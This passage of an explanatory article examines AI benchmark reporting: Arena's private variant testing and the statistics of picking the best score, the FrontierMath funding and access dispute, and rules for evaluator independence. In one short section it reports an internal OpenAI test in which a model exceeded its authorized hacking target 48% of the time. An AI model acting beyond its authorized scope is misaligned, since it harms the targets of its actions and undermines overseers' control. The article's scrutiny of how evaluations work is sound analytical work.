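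India's government faces the same problem with the models it supports. Of the 12 organizations in its programme, only Sarvam AI had published results in several areas. Sarvam's larger model scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, a set of school competition problems, but the leading developers no longer report either test. No Indian model had a score on the newer coding tests that those developers do report. Agarwal and Jain could not tell whether the Indian models would do badly on these tests or whether nobody had published the results. They suggest that public funders should consider benchmark reporting, which seems sensible because a funder can require recipients to run specified tests.

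### Why developers write their own tests

Developers have good reasons not to keep using the same independent benchmarks. Old tests saturate, as GPQA Diamond nearly has, or turn out to be faulty, as SWE-bench Verified did. A university group could need longer to write a replacement than the time between two model releases.

Developers also choose different benchmarks because their products differ. OpenAI promotes Astra for office work and for operating a computer, so it tests the model on design, data science and moving databases from one system to another. A customer would learn little about how well it does these tasks from a mathematics contest.

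Sometimes a developer also knows about a problem before anyone outside has a test for it. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when it faces a very hard or impossible hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

But outsiders can't rerun a test that exists only inside a company. OpenAI labels eight of its 40 rows as internal. Four of those rows include a rival's score, and Astra beats the rivals in all four. Astra may be better at those tasks, which OpenAI chose because its customers need them. But it would also score higher if OpenAI's engineers had spent months improving it on tasks that resembled the test, while Anthropic's engineers had never seen the test.

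A developer can remove much of this doubt by publishing the test, as OpenAI did with GDPval, so that outsiders can run it on everyone's models.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Developers can also choose among models. The best-known case involves Arena, the leaderboard based on visitors' votes, which was then called Chatbot Arena.

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank sports teams. If *d* is model A's rating minus model B's, the chance that A wins a vote is

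*P* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead wins 76%. The operator finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Beating a strong model therefore raises a rating more than beating a weak one, and the operator can use shared opponents to compare two models that were never matched directly.

A rating is uncertain because it comes from a limited number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents, the share of *n* votes that a model wins has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. Near an even match, one rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.00144, so the rating's standard error is about 347/√*n* points, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

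### Meta's 27 variants

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4. An entry called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" took second place on Chatbot Arena, according to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The model that people could download was a different version. LMArena, the site's operator, said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customized "to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked far lower.

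Meta had also tested many candidates beforehand. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models and collected further votes from the site between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and no academic lab had any. Developers could see the private results before deciding which model to release.

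Many of the study's authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say the low number of votes for one of Cohere's models led them to investigate.

### The best of 27

Private testing can raise a score even if none of the variants is better than the others. Suppose 27 variants have the same true rating, and each one's rating is estimated from independent votes. Each estimate has a 97.7% chance of being less than two standard errors above the true rating. The chance that this holds for all 27 is 0.977²⁷, or about 53%, so there is about a 47% chance that at least one estimate is too high by two standard errors or more.

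The expected value of the highest estimate, in standard errors, is

27 ∫ *x* *φ*(*x*) *Φ*(*x*)²⁶ d*x* ≈ 2.0

where *φ* is the normal bell curve and *Φ*(*x*) is the chance that a single estimate falls below *x*. The integral adds up every possible highest value, weighted by the chance that one variant lands there and the other 26 land below it. The same calculation for other numbers of variants gives:

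| Equally good variants | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, with 1,000 votes each | In points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, so a limit of ten would leave most of it in place. A 22-point advantage means winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%, which is a small difference but can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

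Ordinary benchmark tables can contain a milder version of this effect. OpenAI reports each score at whichever effort setting gave the highest result. If several settings are about equally good, the highest score will usually be a little too high. When the model answers the same questions at each setting, the scores tend to rise and fall together, so the excess is smaller than in the Arena example.

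### The dispute over the size of the effect

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the real site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was noise. This is correct, but it doesn't refute the point, because a developer that can pick the higher-scoring copy benefits from that noise.

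The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. This gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference. If so, choosing the better version is partly a legitimate way to improve a product. LMArena made this argument in its first reply, quoted by The Decoder, saying that if private testing helps developers give millions of people what they prefer, "that's a positive thing".

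Singh and colleagues claimed a much larger effect from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. A 100-point gain from ten variants would require scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance produces after 1,000 votes. LMArena was right that the result depended on the spread of scores that Singh and colleagues chose. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table above.

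LMArena also said that it publishes only the score of the model that a developer releases, a reply that disappointed Willison. If the developer sees the private scores before deciding what to release, it can still choose the model that scored highest.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Private variants also give developers data, because a developer that serves its own model on Arena receives the questions visitors ask it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from Reka, a small start-up, took part in more than 3.3%.

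LMArena replied that open models had appeared in 40.9% of comparisons, not the 8.8% it attributed to the study. The gap comes mostly from different definitions of open models. The study's low figure covers only models whose developers publish more than the weights, and adding the other open-weight models brings its total to 38.6%.

The team tested whether the data helps by training versions of one model on different data mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so LMArena rightly objected that the result doesn't measure the gain on Arena itself. The result is still good evidence that a model can learn to score higher on this kind of test without becoming better in general.

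### Arena's new rules

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private score and to limit how many variants each developer could test at a time, for example to three. LMArena did neither. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine models in the first months of 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI.

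LMArena (2025) did change other rules. In May it announced that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. It also promised a public list of retired models, after the study found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing while only 47 were officially retired. In September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), it began to mark as preliminary the score of any released model that had been tested anonymously, regardless of the number of variants.

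New votes reduce the part of a score that came from luck, but only gradually if the old votes still count. Suppose the best of 27 equally good variants scores 13 points too high by luck after 3,000 votes. After another 2,000 votes, the old ones still make up 60% of the total, so the expected excess is about 8 points. It falls to about 1 point after 27,000 new votes.

By April 2026, Arena's rules also addressed the problem of Meta's customized model. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer that wants a model scored before its public release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the tested one. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

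A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this requirement and still lets developers test several variants privately. Arena also gives them conversation data from those tests. A developer can therefore run many private tests to learn what Arena's voters like, and collecting new votes will not remove that advantage.

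## Who pays for benchmarks and who gets to see them

Arena's private tests are one example of how evaluators and developers come to depend on each other. Evaluators need models and the money to test them, and developers have both. Such a tie gives readers a reason to check a score, though it doesn't prove the score is wrong. What they should look for depends on the kind of tie.

### Four ties

| Tie | What it could distort | What outsiders might notice |
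|---|---|---|
| A developer pays the evaluator | Which abilities the evaluator tests and which results it publishes | Topics that suit the funder, or promised results that never appear |
| A developer gives the evaluator early access to models | How bluntly the evaluator reports bad results | Evaluators losing access after a critical report |
| A developer can see the test items | That developer's scores | Better results on items the developer has seen than on items it hasn't |
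| The evaluator sells data or services to developers | The style of the test and the treatment of customers | Customers ranking higher on this leaderboard than on others |

A developer's access to items is the easiest of these ties to check, because the evaluator can hold some items back and compare scores on those with scores on the items the developer has seen. Money and early access are harder to check because they would mainly affect what an evaluator leaves out, including reports it never writes, which outsiders can't see.

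### The FrontierMath contract

The arrangements for FrontierMath involved funding, early access to models and access to the benchmark's questions. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

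Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Under the contract, it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and it had requested this before the announcement. OpenAI agreed only shortly before 20 December, when it presented o3 and the model's score of 25% on the benchmark. About seven hours before that presentation, Epoch AI added a sentence to the FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The sentence didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the solutions.

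Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know either. Epoch AI had made them sign confidentiality agreements and, to prevent leaks, told them not to email problems or put them in online editors. In January 2025 a contractor posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong, complaining about the secrecy.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologized in the comments and said that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. But Epoch AI later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, as long as it didn't name the company, and it had told some of them.

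### What OpenAI could see

Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, except for a separate set that it had not seen. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said at about the same time that this set was still in development. Epoch AI's formal statement described a set of 50 problems, not yet final, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. So when OpenAI announced o3's score, Epoch AI had no finished set to check it against.

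OpenAI later commissioned Tier 4 as well, on stricter terms. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, on the first version of the benchmark, OpenAI's access was as follows:

| Part of FrontierMath | Private problems | Questions OpenAI had | Solutions OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

Epoch AI kept 20 Tier 4 questions back from OpenAI, but it still has to send them to the company whenever it tests an OpenAI model. For one run, after technical problems with the API, Epoch AI's staff used the ordinary ChatGPT website.

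OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, went further and wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all".

### The case against the deal and for it

Critics on LessWrong pointed out that a company banned from training on a benchmark's problems can still use the benchmark to improve its models. If it can run the test whenever it likes, it can try it on dozens of small experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score. It learns much more this way than from a single score on each finished model. Rival developers could not do the same with FrontierMath.

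Some commenters also thought contributors had been misled about what they were helping with. Several mathematicians may have believed they were building a warning system for dangerous capabilities, and might have refused to give an AI company a research tool. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*).

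One commenter urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing. A contributor to the benchmark replied that a written agreement would not be very reassuring, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company kept to it.

The defenders' best argument is that the benchmark might not have existed without OpenAI's funding. A LessWrong user estimated from Epoch AI's job advertisements that it cost between $400,000 and $2 million, and Epoch AI had looked for other funders. Developers also have some reason to protect a good test, because they need to know whether their own models are improving. Glazer said he personally believed OpenAI's score, although Epoch AI could not vouch for it yet. Another commenter noted that OpenAI had received the problems shortly before it announced o3, so it had little time to use them.

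These arguments defend the funding and the score, but not the secrecy. The Decoder similarly held that the missing disclosure did not make the benchmark worse, but that its funding should have been made public from the start.

### Whether access raised OpenAI's scores

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. The 10-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance, but a real advantage of 20 points is also consistent with the data. If OpenAI's access caused the whole gap, the model would have scored about 42% overall without it, instead of 50%.

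This comparison can detect only the benefit of having the solutions, because OpenAI had the questions in both groups. Tier 4 allows a cleaner test, and there the gap runs the other way. The table combines results from Epoch AI, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and the report on GPT-5.4:

| Model | Solved of the 28 problems OpenAI had | Solved of the 20 it didn't have |
|---|---|---|
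| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

Epoch AI correctly concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was no evidence of overfitting. But the three rows are not independent confirmations, because the models faced the same 48 problems, and the 20 may be easier than the 28. Epoch AI could check this by comparing the two groups using models from Anthropic and Google, which never had access to the problems. If those models solved 55% of the 20 but only 10% of the 28, GPT-5.4 Pro's 25% on the 28 would look suspicious.

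Epoch AI has published results unfavorable to OpenAI despite accepting funding from the company. Its score for the released o3 was far below the one OpenAI had announced, and its 2026 results put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on Tier 4. The deal is known to have damaged contributors' trust, but nobody has shown that it distorted a score.

### Epoch AI's funding now

After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information. Its FrontierMath page now mentions OpenAI's funding and access near the top. Epoch AI's *Funders* names its larger donors and clients and says the organization seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes from a partnership.

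The list shows that several of the companies Epoch AI ranks are also its clients. In 2025 xAI and Google DeepMind commissioned evaluations of their own models' mathematical ability, according to Epoch AI (2026). Google DeepMind also commissioned the paper that set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. There is no sign that this tilted the index towards Google, since the recent record holders are Anthropic and OpenAI models. OpenAI's entries for 2026 include an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark's errors that same year.

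Epoch AI doesn't say how much each client paid, and it may leave out engagements under $30,000, so readers can't work out what share of its income comes from developers. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it stands to gain if investors become more optimistic about AI.

Most of Epoch AI's money comes from sources other than AI developers. The gifts with stated amounts on its page total about $50 million since 2022, and roughly $48 million of that came from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI is therefore less dependent on developers but very dependent on a single donor. Coefficient Giving has a reason to want accurate figures, because it uses Epoch AI's research when deciding which AI projects to fund. But if it stopped giving, few other donors on the list could replace it.

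### Other evaluators

METR's stated policy in 2025 was to take no payment from developers for evaluations, although it accepted free model access and computing credits. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, and its staff may have career ties to them. Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one of the evaluators in METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's stock market listing was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have been open about it.

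Early access can mislead the public even when the evaluator behaves well. ARC Prize, another nonprofit, tested a preview of o3 and gave OpenAI an impressive independent score months before customers could use the model. ARC Prize later made clear that the released version was different, but many people who saw the first score probably never saw the correction. An evaluator can reduce this problem by labelling preview scores clearly and agreeing in advance to test the released version too.

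The commercial evaluators sell services to some of the companies they rank. Artificial Analysis publishes its leaderboards free and earns money from subscriptions and private testing. Arena sells evaluations to developers and has taken venture capital, including $100 million in 2025 from a group led by the University of California's investment fund and Andreessen Horowitz, which also invests in AI developers. An evaluator with many customers can risk offending one, but would find it hard to announce that its leaderboard no longer measures anything useful, because that could offend them all.

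Scale AI, which also sells training data, has the closest ties to AI developers. In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% stake in it and hired its chief executive. A company in this position can favour a customer without leaking a test. If the same experts write its private test items and the practice material it sells, its customers' models will learn the style of the test. Wohnig and colleagues classify quality control on Scale's private leaderboards as opaque and internal to the company, so outsiders would have trouble noticing.

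Selling data also gives Scale AI the staff and skills to make good tests. It paid for GSM1k, which exposed inflated scores for several developers' models, and helped make Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index. An Anthropic model, not one of Meta's, leads the Remote Labor Index. This is somewhat reassuring, but a subtler advantage would be hard to detect without a comparable test from another organization.

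### Disclosure rules

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. It would have prevented most of the FrontierMath dispute, because contributors could have made an informed decision about whether to take part. But readers still can't tell from a disclosure how far a tie has affected a score, and disclosure forms reveal only the kinds of ties they cover.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, has a standard for independence called AEF-1. One of several gaps Bak-Coleman lists is that the standard covers an evaluator's staff who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not those who recently left one or have a job offer from one. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. A METR researcher who used to work at OpenAI worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention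 the earlier job.

AEF-1 also bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't bar that developer's competitors from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its outside assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns its stake, the standard requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

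Bak-Coleman describes these evaluations as "clearly captured", which goes beyond the evidence. The examples show that the form has gaps, but they don't show that any evaluator changed a finding. The gaps are easy to close. When American heart associations write medical guidelines, for example, they treat a tie to a competing company as relevant, and a panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote.

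### Access without editorial control

Under another approach, developers provide access and perhaps money, but the evaluator decides what to publish. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under its terms, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. The letter covers risk assessments, not leaderboards. By its standard, Scale AI would be a poor choice for this work, and Epoch AI's eligibility would depend on what counts as "significant" business.

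Evaluators with full editorial control may still soften a report so that the company invites them back. Readers could not detect this from a single report, and Bak-Coleman doubts that a form can deal with it. A contract that guarantees access for several years would help, because the developer could not withdraw access after one bad result. Developers could also pay into a common fund that chooses the evaluators.

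For now, developers set the terms of outside evaluators' access. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors were well chosen but the agreements fell short of Altman's promise.

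Better access would not be enough either. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, makes this point in its title and discusses how to ensure that such evaluations produce useful results. The double-blind test of Gemini illustrates the difference between access and evidence, because its published report gave no scores.

Access to a model produces evidence when the evaluator has chosen the questions beforehand, can compare the answers with something and may publish them. An evaluator inside a company could run an established benchmark on an unreleased model, using the same settings as for public models, so that readers could compare the scores. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late to catch risks from models that a company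 already uses internally. The argument is sound, although Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to do embedded evaluations itself.

### Public money

Governments can pay for benchmarks without needing developers as customers. They can also require a developer to cooperate, which nonprofits cannot do. CAISI's tests of Chinese models show that a government body can test models competently.

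A government may still favour its own country's companies, and its priorities can change suddenly. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump cancelled the order requiring AI companies to give the US government safety-test results before releasing new models, as Meyer reported. A benchmark that needs ten years of consistent funding is safer if it is funded by several governments or an endowment than by one agency's annual budget.

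### Shared governance

Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a system resembling a supervised exam, to keep any single owner from controlling tests. A network of validators from different organizations writes and reviews the items, which stay secret until the test begins. Every model runs in the same sealed environment. After each round, the organizers replace a fixed share of the items, and validators gain or lose standing based on the quality of their work. Any team may enter a model if it covers the computing costs.

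To discourage cheating, validators publish hashes of their items and answers in advance and later reveal a random sample. If a validator has slipped five bad items into a set of 100 and the network reveals ten, the chance of exposing at least one bad item is only about 42%. Revealing more items raises that chance but uses up the secret items faster.

The larger difficulties are practical. A sealed environment needs the model's weights or something like the enclave Google used, and developers of the leading models have rarely agreed to either. The people best qualified to write hard items often work for developers or would like to. Using many validators also increases the number of people who could leak an item. Wohnig and colleagues accept that their system takes more work to set up, and offer it as an addition to open benchmarks, not a replacement.

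They compare the role they want for AI evaluation to Moody's role in financial markets. This is an awkward model because even a respected outside body oversees companies badly if it competes for their business. Moody's earns most of its rating income from the companies whose debt it rates, and it gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

### Accredited auditors

An accreditation system could deal with part of that problem. A public body would set rules on conflicts of interest, check that auditors follow them, and withdraw the licences of those that don't. If it also assigned auditors to developers, no auditor would gain customers by being lenient.

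Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink an already small group of experts. A 48-month ban on testing a former employer, for instance, would exclude many people who know how leading models work. Recusal is a milder option that lets a former employee explain the technology to the auditors but gives them no say in the findings.

Accreditation also doesn't make anyone act on an audit. Torchbearer Community, a campaign group, argues that even trustworthy warnings matter only if someone has to respond to them. That objection is stronger for safety tests than for leaderboards, whose readers can act on a score by choosing another model. For those readers, an accreditor's most useful rule might be that a benchmark's owner must publish who paid for it, who owns the items and who has the answers before the first score appears.
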